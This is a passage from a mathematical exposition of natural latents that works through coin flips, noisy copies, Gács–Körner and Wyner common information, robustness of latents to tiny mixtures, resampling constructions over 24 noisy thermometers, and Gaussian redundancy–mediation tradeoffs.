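Rounding also reduces the stochastic error, from 0.50 bits for the exact bias to 0.15 bits with four digits. But no row of the table has both errors small. Carol can minimize the larger error by rounding to four digits, which makes both errors about half a bit.

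More flips don't improve that compromise. Quadrupling the number of flips halves the standard deviation of the estimate, so she can keep one more digit for the same redundancy error. It also adds 1 bit to the information the batches share, and the extra digit accounts for that bit. Five digits with 4,000 flips therefore give almost the same errors as four digits with 1,000. The proportion of the shared information that the digits account for again improves, from 86% with four digits at 1,000 flips to about 94% with nine digits at a million. It is much harder to determine whether a suitable rounding exists for every stochastic natural latent than whether one exists for a single coin.

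### Too much precision in the data

The proportion of heads in all 2,000 flips is an excellent estimate of the bias but a terrible latent, so Carol can't avoid the problem by using it. Anyone who knows this proportion and the first batch can subtract to find the exact number of heads in the second. The mediation error is 5.09 bits, which is worse than the 3.88 bits for a constant. Because the proportion is a function of the data, its two redundancy errors are equal, at 6.08 bits.

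The last digits of the observed proportion harm mediation because they depend on the exact count in each batch, so fixing them ties the two counts together. This doesn't happen with the true bias, whose last digits are almost unrelated to either batch. If Carol rounds the observed proportion too, keeping only its first four binary digits, the redundancy error drops to about 0.36 bits and the mediation error to about 0.60.

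## A copied bit and a copied million bits, with rare errors

Carol's coin can produce any pair of batches, so only a constant can be recovered exactly from each of the two separately. Much smaller amounts of noise have the same effect.

Let X_1 be a fair bit. With probability 1 − ε, X_2 is a copy of X_1, and otherwise it is an independent fair coin toss. The toss matches X_1 half the time, so the two bits differ with probability ε/2. At ε = 0.01, the pairs (0,0) and (1,1) each have probability 0.4975, and (0,1) and (1,0) each have probability 0.0025.

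### The support graph

The support graph of the pair has the possible values of X_1 on the left and those of X_2 on the right, with a line between two values whenever they can occur together. Its connected components are groups of values linked by lines, directly or through other values, and they correspond to the blocks in the table of joint probabilities. A perfect copy of a bit has two lines, 0–0 and 1–1, and therefore two components. Any noise, however small, adds the lines 0–1 and 1–0, which join everything into one component.

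Let Λ = f_1(X_1) = f_2(X_2) be an exact redund. If a line joins x_1 to x_2, then f_1(x_1) must equal f_2(x_2), because the two values sometimes occur together and the functions always agree. For the noisy copy, the pairs (0,0), (1,0) and (1,1) give f_1(0) = f_2(0) = f_1(1) = f_2(1), so Λ is a constant.

The same argument shows that, in any graph, an exact redund has a single value throughout each component, so the component label, which is the same as the block label, is the largest exact redund. *Common Information, Noise Stability, and Their Extensions* (2022) reaches this result through a random walk. The walk starts at some x_1, moves to an x_2 that can occur with it, then to a new x_1 that can occur with that x_2, and so on. It can reach every value in its component but can never leave the component, and an exact redund can't change from one step to the next.

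The entropy of the component label is the Gács–Körner common information, which Péter Gács and János Körner introduced in 1973. For the clerk's copy, it compares with the other quantities as follows.

| ε | Gács–Körner common information | Mutual information | Error of Λ = X_1, which is H(X_1\|X_2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| 0.001 | 0 bits | 0.994 bits | 0.006 bits |
| 0.01 | 0 bits | 0.955 bits | 0.045 bits |
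| 0.1 | 0 bits | 0.714 bits | 0.286 bits |

Even slight noise drops the common information from 1 bit to 0, but it barely changes the mutual information. The approximate condition is much less sensitive to slight noise than the common information is. At ε = 0.01, the original bit is an exact mediator and a redund to within 0.045 bits, and this error shrinks smoothly to zero as the clerk becomes more reliable.

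The graph can be connected even if most pairs are impossible. Suppose one clock shows a random hour from 1 to 12, and a second clock shows the same hour or the next one with equal probability. Only 24 of the 144 pairs can occur. But hour 1 on the first clock links to hours 1 and 2 on the second, hour 2 on the second links back to hour 2 on the first, and so on around the dial. The clocks have 2.58 bits of mutual information, but their Gács–Körner common information is zero.

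This does not depend on demanding certainty about a single observation, because Gács and Körner's theorem also covers long strings and allows some error there. Suppose Alice has a long string of fair bits, Bob has a noisy copy, and they look for a variable that each can work out from their own string. If their uncertainty about that variable becomes negligible compared with the length of the strings, then so does the variable's entropy, even though the strings share 0.955 bits per position at ε = 0.01. The original proof relied on deep theorems about ergodic processes, but *A short proof of the Gács-Körner theorem* (Csirmaz, 2023) takes only a few pages.

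### Why adding noise to the latent doesn't help

The stochastic form of the redundancy condition tolerates private noise in the latent, but at zero error it allows no more information about the observables than the exact condition does. If both stochastic errors are zero, then for every pair that can occur,

P(λ|x_1) = P(λ|x_1,x_2) = P(λ|x_2)

The distribution of Λ is therefore the same at both ends of every line in the support graph, and so it is the same throughout each component. Once an observer knows the component label C, the observables reveal nothing more about Λ:

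I(Λ;X) = I(Λ;C) ≤ H(C)

This is the structure theorem for latents with zero stochastic error. *Copying versus self-construction in cellular automata* (2026) includes it as a proposition about finite-valued variables. *On the Intersection and Composition properties of conditional independence* (2025) links it to an exercise in Csiszár and Körner's information theory textbook and treats the case of a connected graph separately. In that case, which includes any noisy copy of a bit, Λ must be independent of both observables.

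The theorem is as fragile as the exact condition, because a latent with almost no error can contain far more than the component label. At ε = 0.001, Λ = X_1 has a stochastic error of only 0.006 bits but contains a full bit of information about the data, while H(C) is zero. *Copying versus self-construction in cellular automata* leaves open whether an approximate version of the theorem holds in algorithmic information theory, which measures information by program length, if a more suitable kind of common information replaces the label.

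Kleinman, Achille and colleagues (2022), in *Gács-Körner Common Information Variational Autoencoder*, relaxed the definition in much the same way. They wanted a neural network to learn what two views of a scene have in common, so they let the shared variable be random, provided that both views give it the same distribution. By the argument above, such a variable still has at most H(C) bits of information about either view, so this doesn't raise the maximum. In training, though, they penalized differences between the two distributions instead of forbidding them, so the network can also keep information that the views only nearly share. They tested the network on pairs of pictures that differed in the colours of the floor, the wall and the object but agreed in everything else, and it separated the shared features from the rest.

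### When an exact natural latent exists

Wentworth and Lorell show that an exact natural latent exists if and only if the observables are independent given the value of a deterministic constraint between them. For two observables, the support graph makes this easy to check. An exact natural latent is the largest exact redund, so it can only be the component label, and it exists if and only if X_1 and X_2 are independent within each component.

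Since each observable determines C, the information they share splits into two parts:

I(X_1;X_2) = H(C) + I(X_1;X_2|C)

The second part is the label's mediation error, so the Gács–Körner common information never exceeds the mutual information. The two are equal exactly when the label is a mediator, and *Privacy-Utility Tradeoffs under Constrained Data Release Mechanisms* (2017) gives the same criterion.

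The bike with two patches passes this test, because the gloss of one patch is independent of the gloss of the other once the colour is known. Suppose instead that the clerk copies two bits, the first perfectly and the second with ε = 0.01. The support graph has two components, labelled by the first bit. The records share 1.955 bits, but the label accounts for only 1 of them and leaves 0.955 unexplained, so these records have no exact natural latent.

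Allowing private noise in the latent doesn't change the answer. If Λ has no stochastic redundancy error, its mediation error is I(X_1;X_2) − I(X_1;Λ), and by the structure theorem this is at least I(X_1;X_2) − H(C).

An informative exact natural latent is also an exact redund, so it too needs some pairs of values to be impossible. This surprised readers of *Natural Latents: The Math*, one of whom suggested in the discussion that a distribution with no zeros could easily satisfy the conditions if each variable had some irreducible noise. The reply was that if one chunk of the gas gives an estimate of 10°C, the probability that another chunk gives 20°C must be almost zero, or else the first chunk hasn't revealed the temperature. A distribution with no zeros has an exact natural latent only if its observables are independent.

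No finite amount of data can distinguish an impossible pair of values from a very rare one, so an observer can't confirm from data alone that an informative exact redund exists.

When a pair of observables has no exact natural latent, the total error of a latent over that pair can't be made arbitrarily small. Csirmaz considers a latent's mediation error and its two stochastic redundancy errors over a fixed pair. Any combination of errors that some latent achieves is also achieved by one with at most |X_1||X_2| + 3 values, where |X_i| is the number of values X_i can take. For a pair of bits, that is seven values. The achievable combinations therefore form a closed and bounded set, so the total error has a minimum, which is above zero if no latent has all three errors equal to zero. For the clerk's copy at ε = 0.01, this minimum is at most 0.045 bits, the total for Λ = X_1.

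### Two agents and a million-bit channel

The guarantee of translation assumes that Alice and Bob make exactly the same predictions about the observables. Wentworth's *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (2024) considers the case where they only nearly agree. It uses a communication channel to show that their predictions can differ by a small KL divergence without their natural latents containing the same information to within a small multiple of that divergence.

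X_1 is a message of a million fair bits that goes into the channel, and X_2 is the million bits that come out. If the channel works, X_2 is a perfect copy of X_1. If it is broken, X_2 is a fresh random string. Call the first distribution P_0 and the second Q_0. Alice is almost sure that the channel works and Bob is almost sure that it is broken, but each gives the other possibility a probability of 2⁻⁵⁰, or about one in a quadrillion:

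P = (1 − 2⁻⁵⁰)P_0 + 2⁻⁵⁰Q_0

Q = 2⁻⁵⁰P_0 + (1 − 2⁻⁵⁰)Q_0

Alice's distribution P is just the clerk's copy again, with a million-bit string in place of the bit and ε = 2⁻⁵⁰.

Alice uses the message X_1 as her latent. It is an exact mediator, and X_1 obviously determines it. The output X_2 determines it too unless the channel is broken, in which case a million bits remain unknown. The redundancy error is therefore about

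10⁶/2⁵⁰ ≈ 9 × 10⁻¹⁰ bits

Bob's latent is a constant, so its only error is the mediation error, which equals the information that X_1 and X_2 share under Q. This error is also about 10⁶/2⁵⁰ bits, because Bob gives the channel a 2⁻⁵⁰ chance of carrying a million bits. Under its owner's predictions, each latent is natural to within a billionth of a bit, even though Alice's contains a million bits more than Bob's, which contains none.

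The divergence between the agents is much smaller than that. Alice expects the two strings to match. Her probability for any particular matching pair is about 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰, and Bob's is about 2⁻⁵⁰ times hers, so D(P‖Q) is about log₂ 2⁵⁰ = 50 bits. Bob expects the strings to differ. Alice's probability for any particular mismatched pair is about 2⁻⁵⁰ times his, so D(Q‖P) is also about 50 bits.

For a channel of N bits and a probability of 2⁻ᴹ, the errors are about N/2ᴹ and the divergence is about M bits. Adding 10 bits to the divergence allows a channel 1,024 times as wide with the same errors, so the difference between the latents can grow exponentially with the divergence. (*Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* gives the divergence as about 2⁻ᴹ in its general formula, but its calculation for the million-bit channel gives M.) But the errors are small only if M is well above log₂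 N, which is about 20 for a million bits. The example therefore doesn't show that two agents can have such different latents when their predictions diverge by only a fraction of a bit.

The trouble arises because each error is an average. Alice's error is tiny because she multiplies a million-bit failure by a one-in-a-quadrillion chance. Bob considers that failure almost certain, so by his predictions her latent has a redundancy error of nearly a million bits.

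Exact natural latents don't have this problem. Wentworth and Lorell prove that if a diagram holds exactly under Q, its error under P is at most D(P‖Q), a rule they call factorization transfer. If Bob had a latent that was exactly natural under Q, it would still be an exact redund under Alice's predictions, because a finite divergence means that anything impossible under Q is impossible under P. It would also be a mediator to within 50 bits. Alice's own latent could then have at most about 50 bits of entropy given Bob's. This bound doesn't apply to the channel because Bob's constant isn't quite an exact mediator.

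### What to do about it

Wentworth proposes several solutions. One is to measure closeness differently, since P and Q are intuitively very different distributions. This would mean giving up KL divergence, which fits well with the rest of information theory and with the thermodynamics that Wentworth hopes to connect it to. A commenter suggests that a better measure would account for interventions, because people use concepts to control the world as well as to predict it. Two distributions would then be close if someone relying on either one would take similar actions.

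One could instead require latents that survive an update from one distribution to the other. An addition to the post from July 2024 proves a bound for latents that each agent builds by resampling every observable from the others. On average under P, the agents' distributions for this latent given the data diverge by at most n × D(P‖Q), where n is the number of observables. For the channel, the bound is 2 × 50 = 100 bits instead of a million. Wentworth calls the bound mediocre because it grows with n.

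The theory could also have both agents look for latents that are natural over the true distribution of the environment. Or both agents could start from a universal prior, which gives more weight to hypotheses that shorter programs can express. *A Solomonoff Inductor Walks Into a Bar* sets out a version of natural latents for such agents, in which the divergence between their priors adds to the error bounds.

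Several commenters doubted that there was anything to fix. One gave the example of two competing theories for predicting brain activity. If a short paper reported a decisive experiment, neuroscientists who read it would reorganize their whole picture of the brain. The paper would contain very little information compared with the brain, but nobody would call the change a mistake. Another compared such shifts to phase changes in physics and said people should expect them, though preferably at rare points. A third pointed out that two AI systems trained on slightly different data are unlikely to differ in the way that Alice and Bob do.

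These replies are convincing about the channel. Alice and Bob disagree about whether a million bits get through, so it would be odd if their concepts matched. *Minimal Motivation of Natural Latents* calls tiny mixtures the "main remaining loophole" in the argument for natural latents, but adds that the agents could in principle resolve such differences by experiment. Here a single message would be enough, because Bob will conclude that the channel works if a million random bits come out exactly as they went in.

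A guarantee that fails whenever two agents disagree about something important is less useful than it first appeared. The most promising reply lets Alice and Bob share a latent before they run the experiment. A commenter asked whether realistic agents would derive one latent for the whole mixture, since they might instead keep a separate latent and a probability for each hypothesis.

This suggestion works very well for the channel. Let the latent be the message if X_1 and X_2 match, and "no match" otherwise. If the latent is a message, it determines both strings. If it is "no match", the strings are independent except that they can't be equal, and this dependence is negligible for strings this long. So the latent is almost exactly a mediator. An agent who sees either string alone knows what the message would be, but not whether the strings match. The redundancy error for each agent is therefore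 the entropy of an event with probability 2⁻⁵⁰, about 5 × 10⁻¹⁴ bits. The table gives the larger of each latent's mediation and redundancy errors.

| Latent | Error by Alice's predictions | Error by Bob's predictions |
|---|---|---|
| A constant | about 10⁶ bits | 9 × 10⁻¹⁰ bits |
| The message X_1 | 9 × 10⁻¹⁰ bits | about 10⁶ bits |
| The message if the strings match, otherwise "no match" | 5 × 10⁻¹⁴ bits | 5 × 10⁻¹⁴ bits |

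The shared latent is better for each agent than the one in the original example, by a factor of nearly 20,000. Alice and Bob mean the same thing by it, even though it contains almost a million bits under Alice's predictions and almost none under Bob's.

The shared latent also remains usable if the probabilities change. If the channel works with probability w, the latent's error is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability w, which is never more than 1 bit. The redundancy error of the message X_1, however, rises from a billionth of a bit to nearly a thousand bits when the chance of a broken channel rises from 2⁻⁵⁰ to 2⁻¹⁰.

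*A Robust Natural Latent Over A Mixture Distribution*, a follow-up from August 2024, proves a useful consequence of this kind of robustness. If a latent is natural over a mixture of distributions, and stays natural when the mixture's weights change, then it is approximately natural over each distribution separately. For redundancy, the error under the mixture is at least the weighted average of the errors under its parts, so the error under any one part is at most the mixture's error divided by that part's weight. The broken channel has a weight of 2⁻⁵⁰, so the bound on the error for Alice's X_1 under it is about a million bits, which is very close to the actual error.

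## Twenty-four noisy thermometers: recovery from one reading or from all but one

With two observables, recovering a latent from one of them is the same as recovering it from all but one. With more than two, a latent can be almost fully recoverable from all but one observable, yet far from recoverable from just one. *Calculating Natural Latents via Resampling* measures both kinds of recovery on a system that amounts to 24 imperfect thermometers in the same bucket of water.

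The temperature θ has a standard normal distribution, with mean 0 and variance 1, and each thermometer adds its own noise:

X_i = θ + 0.5 Z_i for i = 1, ..., 24

The Z_i are independent standard normal variables. Once θ is fixed, each reading varies only through its own noise, so θ is an exact mediator. The readings are strongly dependent when θ is not fixed, since replacing θ with a constant would leave a mediation error of 24.6 bits.

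For normal variables, the reciprocals of the variances add up. The prior contributes 1 and each reading contributes 1/0.25 = 4, so after k readings the variance of θ is 1/(1 + 4k). The deterministic error of θ is infinite, as it was for Carol's exact bias, but the stochastic error is finite. It is what the other 24 − k readings would add:

I(θ; other readings | k readings) = ½ log₂(97/(1 + 4k))

| Readings seen | Standard deviation of θ | Information about θ | What the other readings add |
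|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.447 | 1.161 bits | 2.139 bits |
| 8 | 0.174 | 2.522 bits | 0.778 bits |
| 12 | 0.143 | 2.807 bits | 0.493 bits |
| 23 | 0.104 | 3.270 bits | 0.030 bits |

Strong redundancy requires I(Λ; other observables | X_i) ≤ ε for every i, so any single observable must carry all but ε bits of the information that the full set has about Λ. Weak redundancy requires I(Λ; X_i | other observables) ≤ ε for every i, so the same must hold for any set that leaves out just one observable. θ has a strong error of 2.139 bits and a weak error of 0.030 bits. A comment under *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* treats both conditions as cases of a general scheme that lists the sets of observables that must each reveal the latent.

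Adding thermometers widens the gap between the two errors. With 1,000 of them, the weak error is 0.0007 bits. The strong error is 4.8 bits, because a single reading lacks the information in the other 999.

Better thermometers don't help either, because the strong error rises towards ½ log₂ 24 = 2.29 bits as the noise shrinks, although *Calculating Natural Latents via Resampling* describes θ as strongly redundant when the noise is small. One reading does supply a larger proportion of the available information about θ when there is less noise: 35% at the original noise level and 65% if the noise is a tenth as large.

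### Sorting the observables into batches

Weak redundancy, which Wentworth and Lorell required at first, covers more latents but weakens the guarantee that a mediator determines a redund. Let M be an exact mediator, and let R be a latent that is independent of M given the data. Going through the observables one at a time with the chain rule gives

I(R;X|M) ≤ Σ I(R; X_i | other observables)

The left-hand side is the information about the data that R contains and M lacks. If each weak error is ε, the bound is nε, which is why Wentworth and Lorell called it "somewhat unimpressive". Under strong redundancy the bound is 2ε for any number of observables.

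They suggested sorting the observables into two or three batches and treating each batch as one observable. For example, 1,000 rolls of a die, with every possible bias equally likely, together provide about 17.6 bits of information about the bias. Leaving out one roll loses only 0.004 bits, but a single roll provides only half a bit, so the strong error is about 17 bits. If the rolls are split into two batches of 500, each batch lacks about 2.5 bits of the total. With three batches, each lacks about 4 bits.

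For the thermometers, sorting has a similar effect on the strong error, but it doesn't tighten the bound.

| Batches | Error from one batch | Error from all but one | Most that an exact mediator can miss about θ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 single readings | 2.139 bits | 0.030 bits | 0.73 bits |
| 3 batches of 8 | 0.778 bits | 0.289 bits | 0.87 bits |
| 2 batches of 12 | 0.493 bits | 0.493 bits | 0.99 bits |

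The last column adds up the all-but-one errors. Grouping these readings into batches doesn't improve the translation guarantee, because the weak error falls almost exactly as fast as the number of observables rises. The nε bound is bad only if the error per observable stays fixed as n grows. Batches do allow the use of theorems that need strong redundancy, and they make the mediation condition easier to meet, since the latent no longer has to explain dependence within a batch. Wentworth and Lorell add that strong redundancy over every small piece is far more than two agents need to show that their latents match. Two or three batches are enough, as long as both latents qualify over the same batches.

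Some ordinary concepts fit neither version comfortably. In the discussion of *Natural Latents: The Concepts*, a reader pointed out that one small cube of space gives very little information about whether it belongs to a dog. They considered treating "dog" as a latent over successive moments of a 3D recording, each of which shows a whole dog, but thought this gave up too much, since many concepts seem to depend on how the parts fit together. One of the post's authors agreed that full strong redundancy is the wrong condition for most everyday abstraction. Weak redundancy does allow for information that no single part contains, as when any two of three bits determine the third.

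### A latent made by drawing every reading again

The temperature, the bias and the median were each guessed and then tested. Wentworth and Lorell conjectured in December 2023 that a natural latent, if one exists, can be computed from the distribution of the observables alone. Six months later they proved a version of this for strong redundancy.

Their latent is X′, pronounced "X prime". For every i at once, draw a new value X′_i from the distribution of X_i given all the other observables:

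P(X′ = x′ | X = x) = ∏ P(X_i = x′_i | the other observables have their values in x)

We construct X′_1 from the other 23 readings. Given those readings, θ is normally distributed with mean 4/93 of their sum and variance 1/93. We draw a temperature from this distribution and add fresh thermometer noise to get X′_1. We repeat this for each of the 24 readings, so X′_2 uses a new temperature drawn given all the readings except X_2.

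The bike example shows why this should work. Each patch determines the other's colour but not its gloss. Redrawing both patches therefore keeps the colour and replaces each patch's gloss with a fresh coin toss, so X′ reveals only the colour of the original picture. The coin tosses add 2 bits to the deterministic error and nothing to the stochastic error. X′ is usually noisy in this way, and the theorems about it concern the stochastic form.

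An earlier version of the idea appears in *What is it that makes the concept of “pencil” a good abstraction?*, where the observables are genomes. Each of many steps replaces a randomly chosen genome with one drawn from a distribution informed by the rest. A sequence that all the genomes share survives, while a mutation found in a tenth of them appears in the replacement about a tenth of the time.

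Repeatedly redrawing a randomly chosen thermometer reading given the other 23 eventually erases all information about the original temperature. Each step shrinks the expected sum of the readings by one part in 2,232, so the sum halves after about 1,550 steps. *approximate natural latents have exact prices* uses endless redrawing of this kind to show that, for imperfectly correlated Gaussian readings, a latent with zero weak error must be independent of all of them. Exact weak redundancy, like exact strong redundancy, therefore allows only uninformative latents here, even though θ misses it by only 0.030 bits. Redrawing every reading just once loses very little information, since X′ contains 3.291 bits about the readings, compared with 3.300 for θ.

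### Why a low redundancy error is enough for X′

A constant has no redundancy error and explains nothing. X′ can't cheat in this way, because its redundancy error limits its mediation error. Write "others" for all the observables except X_j. The strong redundancy error is

I(X′; others | X_j) = H(others|X_j) − H(others|X_j,X′)

X′_j comes from the distribution of X_j given the others, so the pair (others, X′_j) has the same joint distribution as the pair (others, X_j). The redrawn value is therefore exactly as informative about the others as the original:

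H(others|X_j) = H(others|X′_j) ≥ H(others|X′)

The inequality holds because X′ includes X′_j. Putting this into the first line gives

I(X′; others | X_j) ≥ H(others|X′) − H(others|X_j,X′) = I(X_j; others | X′)

The right-hand side is the part of the dependence between X_j and the other observables that X′ does not explain. If a single observable carries nearly all the information that the full data contain about X′, then X′ must account for nearly all of that observable's dependence on the rest. The mediation error for the whole set is at most the sum of these bounds over the observables.

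X′ avoids the problem because the distribution of the observables determines it completely, so nobody can choose it. It becomes pure noise only when the observables are independent, and then there is no dependence between them to explain.

### The guarantee, and how far it reaches

The second theorem in *Calculating Natural Latents via Resampling* shows that X′ can't be much worse than the best available latent. If some latent Λ has mediation error ε_med and strong redundancy error ε_red, then X′ has a strong redundancy error of at most 9ε_med + 7ε_red. The proof needs at least three observables. Wentworth and Lorell thought the factors of 9 and 7 were ugly and invited readers to improve them.

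Their first step is useful in its own right. If Λ is nearly natural, any one observable nearly mediates between any two others:

I(X_j;X_k|X_i) ≤ ε_med + ε_red

Any information that X_j and X_k still share once X_i is known must either be in Λ, where it counts as redundancy error, or be not explained by Λ. The same inequality holds if X_j and X_k are groups of observables.

The rest can be done with the chain rule, which gives smaller factors for three observables. Given the data, the parts of X′ are independent of one another, so the error of X′ from X_i is at most the sum of the errors of its parts. For a part X′_k with k ≠ i, the error is the information X_k shares with the remaining observables given X_i, which is at most ε_med + ε_red by the first step. The part X′_i comes from the observables other than X_i. If we split these into two groups, either group nearly suffices for drawing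 X′_i, by the first step. X′_i is therefore an approximate redund over the two groups, and Λ is a mediator between them, so the argument that a mediator determines a redund gives an error of at most 3(ε_med + ε_red). With n observables, the total is (n + 2)(ε_med + ε_red), which is 5(ε_med + ε_red) when n = 3.

This bound grows with n, and some growth is unavoidable. Take 24 fair coins that are independent except that the number of heads is even with probability 3/4. Any 23 of them are fully independent. A constant has no redundancy error and a mediation error of 0.19 bits, so factors of 9 and 7 would limit the error of X′ to 1.7 bits. But each coin is redrawn given the other 23, and with probability 3/4 it lands on the side that would make the number of heads even. Each redrawn coin therefore carries 0.19 bits of information about the others, and the information from the 24 redrawn coins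 barely overlaps, so the redundancy error of X′ is about 4.5 bits. Wentworth and Lorell's diagrams show three observables, and their factors can't hold for 24 separate ones in general. The factors do hold if someone sorts the data into three batches and redraws each batch as a whole.

The bound on X′ for agents whose predictions differ also grows with n, so *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* suggests using natural latents over only a few variables at a time.

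A similar-sounding theorem turned out to be false. Wentworth and Lorell's *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)* (2025) redraws the latent from one observable, instead of redrawing the observables from each other. In October 2025, Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood found that its proof replaces the KL divergence with an approximation that is accurate only when two distributions give each outcome nearly the same probability. The proof tries to reach that situation by scaling the errors down, but this shrinks both probabilities together and leaves their ratio unchanged. Gillen and Harwood also found counterexamples, including a family in which the error grows by an unlimited factor. (Lorell's *Resampling Conserves Redundancy & Mediation (Approximately) Under the Jensen-Shannon Divergence* proves a version with a different measure of error.)

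The flaw doesn't affect X′. Neither the proof that redundancy limits mediation nor the chain-rule argument for the guarantee relies on approximating a divergence, and the 2024 proof doesn't use the false theorem.

### What 2.13 bits rules out

Wentworth and Lorell computed X′ for the 24 thermometers from the distribution of the readings alone, without telling the program about θ.

| Error | θ | X′ |
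|---|---|---|
| Mediation | 0 bits | 0.001 bits |
| Strong redundancy | 2.139 bits | 2.131 bits |
| Weak redundancy | 0.0304 bits | 0.0301 bits |

X′ recovers nearly everything that θ explains. Its redundancy error is slightly lower because it contains 0.009 bits less in total, while one reading gives almost the same 1.16 bits about either latent. The lower error therefore doesn't show that X′ represents temperature better.

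Wentworth and Lorell take the table as evidence that the system has an approximate natural latent. That overstates how well strong redundancy holds, since one reading misses about two thirds of the information that all 24 give about θ. They also conclude that no latent over these readings has 9ε_med + 7ε_red below 2.13 bits. An exact mediator would then have a strong redundancy error of at least 0.30 bits, and no latent could have both errors below 0.13 bits.

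The coins show that this inference isn't safe for 24 observables, but the conclusion is true, and the first step of the proof gives a much better limit without X′. Set one reading aside and split the other 23 into groups of 12 and 11. Given the first reading, the two groups still share

½ log₂((53 × 49)/(5 × 97)) = 1.21 bits

So ε_med + ε_red is at least 1.21 bits for every latent over the 24 readings, and at least one of the two errors must exceed 0.6 bits. The sum is 2.139 bits for θ and 2.132 bits for X′. Neither argument rules out a latent with a sum between 1.21 and 2.13 bits.

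When the readings are grouped into three batches of eight, the same calculation gives a minimum total error of only 0.20 bits, which leaves room for a much better latent than 24 separate readings allow.

A reader asked how the construction might help find natural latents in a language model such as Llama. The reply was that people will usually first find some internal signal by whatever method they can and then check whether it meets the conditions. X′ is mainly for the less common case when someone needs to rule out anything better, for example when designing a toy environment with known natural latents in which to train a system.

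## Two correlated Gaussian readings: how small the redundancy error can be

Over 24 thermometers, the smallest possible sum of mediation and redundancy error is somewhere between 1.21 and 2.13 bits. With only two thermometers, there is an exact answer. A July 2026 LessWrong post on Gaussian natural latents derives it from an identity called the sum rule, which holds for any latent over any two observables:

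I(Λ;X_2|X_1) + I(Λ;X_1|X_2) = I(Λ;X) − I(X_1;X_2) + I(X_1;X_2|Λ)

The left-hand side is the sum of the two stochastic redundancy errors. The right-hand side is the latent's information about the data, minus the information the observables share, plus the mediation error. If a latent contains more information about the data than the observables share, the excess can't be available from both of them, so it counts as redundancy error. If the latent also fails to explain some of what they share, more of its content must come from elsewhere, and the mediation error adds that amount.

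The proof uses the chain rule for mutual information. First split the latent's information about the data into what X_1 provides and what X_2 then adds:

I(Λ;X_2|X_1) = I(Λ;X) − I(Λ;X_1)

Then write what X_2 and Λ together tell about X_1 in two ways, once with X_2 first and once with Λ first:

I(X_1;X_2) + I(Λ;X_1|X_2) = I(Λ;X_1) + I(X_1;X_2|Λ)

If we solve the second line for I(Λ;X_1|X_2) and add the first, I(Λ;X_1) cancels, leaving the sum rule. *On Wyner's Common Information in the Gaussian Case* (Sula and Gastpar, 2019) already used this identity in one line of a proof.

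If Λ is constant, both sides are zero. On the right, the information term is zero because the latent has no information about the data, and the other two terms cancel because it leaves all the dependence between X_1 and X_2 unexplained. If Λ = X_1, the mediation error is zero and both sides equal H(X_1|X_2), as they should for the clerk's copy.

### The smallest exact mediator

Let X_1 and X_2 be Gaussian readings with variance 1 and correlation ρ between 0 and 1. The readings of two thermometers from the bucket, rescaled to variance 1, are an example with ρ = 0.8. If the noise in each reading were as large as the natural variation in temperature, ρ would be 0.5, and if it were a third as large, ρ would be 0.9.

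An exact mediator has no mediation error, and I(X_1;X_2) is fixed, so the sum rule says that its redundancy errors are smallest when it contains as little as possible about the data. In 1975, Aaron Wyner studied this minimum, the least information about the data that an exact mediator can have. Information theorists call it the Wyner common information. For two Gaussian readings it is

½ log₂((1+ρ)/(1−ρ))

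The mediator that attains it is a standard normal variable W such that

X_i = √ρ W + √(1−ρ) N_i

where N_1 and N_2 are independent standard normal noise. W is simply the temperature behind two equally noisy thermometers. The readings share ½ log₂(1/(1−ρ²)) bits, and subtracting this from the Wyner common information gives a total redundancy error of log₂(1+ρ). For W the total is split evenly. Another mediator could have a lower error from one of the readings, but the larger of its two errors must be at least ½ log₂(1+ρ).

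| Correlation ρ | Information the readings share | Information in the smallest exact mediator | Its error from each reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.208 bits | 0.792 bits | 0.292 bits |
| 0.8 | 0.737 bits | 1.585 bits | 0.424 bits |
| 0.9 | 1.198 bits | 2.124 bits | 0.463 bits |
| 0.99 | 2.826 bits | 3.818 bits | 0.496 bits |

At ρ = 0.5, the error from each reading is larger than all the information the readings share. At higher correlations, the error is a smaller fraction of the shared information, but it keeps rising in bits. It approaches half a bit as ρ approaches 1, the same amount that Carol's second batch of flips added about her coin. At ρ = 1 the readings are identical, so X_1 is an exact natural latent and the error drops to zero.

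The jump looks stranger in bits than in degrees. One reading determines W to within a standard deviation of √(1−ρ), and both together to within √((1−ρ)/(1+ρ)). At ρ = 0.9999 those are 0.01 and 0.007, so the second reading still adds almost half a bit but reduces the standard deviation by only about 0.003.

### Leaving some of the correlation unexplained

A latent that explains a little less can be much easier to recover. Let α be the correlation that remains between the two readings once the latent is known, so that α = 0 for an exact mediator and α = ρ for a constant. For Gaussian latents, the mediation error is

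m = ½ log₂(1/(1−α²))

The smallest possible redundancy error from each reading, when the two errors are equal, is then

r = ½ log₂((1+ρ)/(1+α))

In terms of m alone, α = √(1 − 2^(−2m)), which gives the whole tradeoff curve in closed form:

r = ½ log₂((1+ρ)/(1 + √(1 − 2^(−2m))))

To reach the curve, take the construction for W but let the noise in the two readings have correlation α:

X_i = σW + √(1−σ²) N_i, with σ² = (ρ−α)/(1−α)

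Given the data, W is a multiple of X_1 + X_2 plus independent random noise. More noise moves the latent towards the constant. Too little noise is also harmful, because if we know the sum of the two readings very precisely, a high value for one implies a low value for the other. The observed proportion of heads in all of Carol's flips was a terrible latent for the same reason.

It is easy to check that W has these errors but hard to show that no other latent does better. By the sum rule, minimizing the total redundancy error at a fixed m is the same as minimizing the latent's information about the data, which is a relaxed version of Wyner's problem. Sula and Gastpar solved it for Gaussian observables by proving that a Gaussian latent does at least as well as any other. Standard methods of convex optimization don't apply because averaging two exact mediators' conditional distributions generally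 doesn't give another exact mediator. A more familiar inequality shows only that an exact mediator must contain at least I(X_1;X_2)/ρ bits. At ρ = 0.9 this bound is 1.33 bits, well below the true minimum of 2.12.

The table follows the curve for ρ = 0.9.

| Correlation left unexplained, α | Mediation error | Redundancy error from each reading | Latent's information about the data |
|---|---|---|---|
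| 0 (the smallest exact mediator) | 0 bits | 0.463 bits | 2.124 bits |
| 0.1 | 0.007 bits | 0.394 bits | 1.979 bits |
| 0.3 | 0.068 bits | 0.274 bits | 1.677 bits |
| 0.474 | 0.183 bits | 0.183 bits | 1.381 bits |
| 0.7 | 0.486 bits | 0.080 bits | 0.873 bits |
| 0.9 (a constant) | 1.198 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits |

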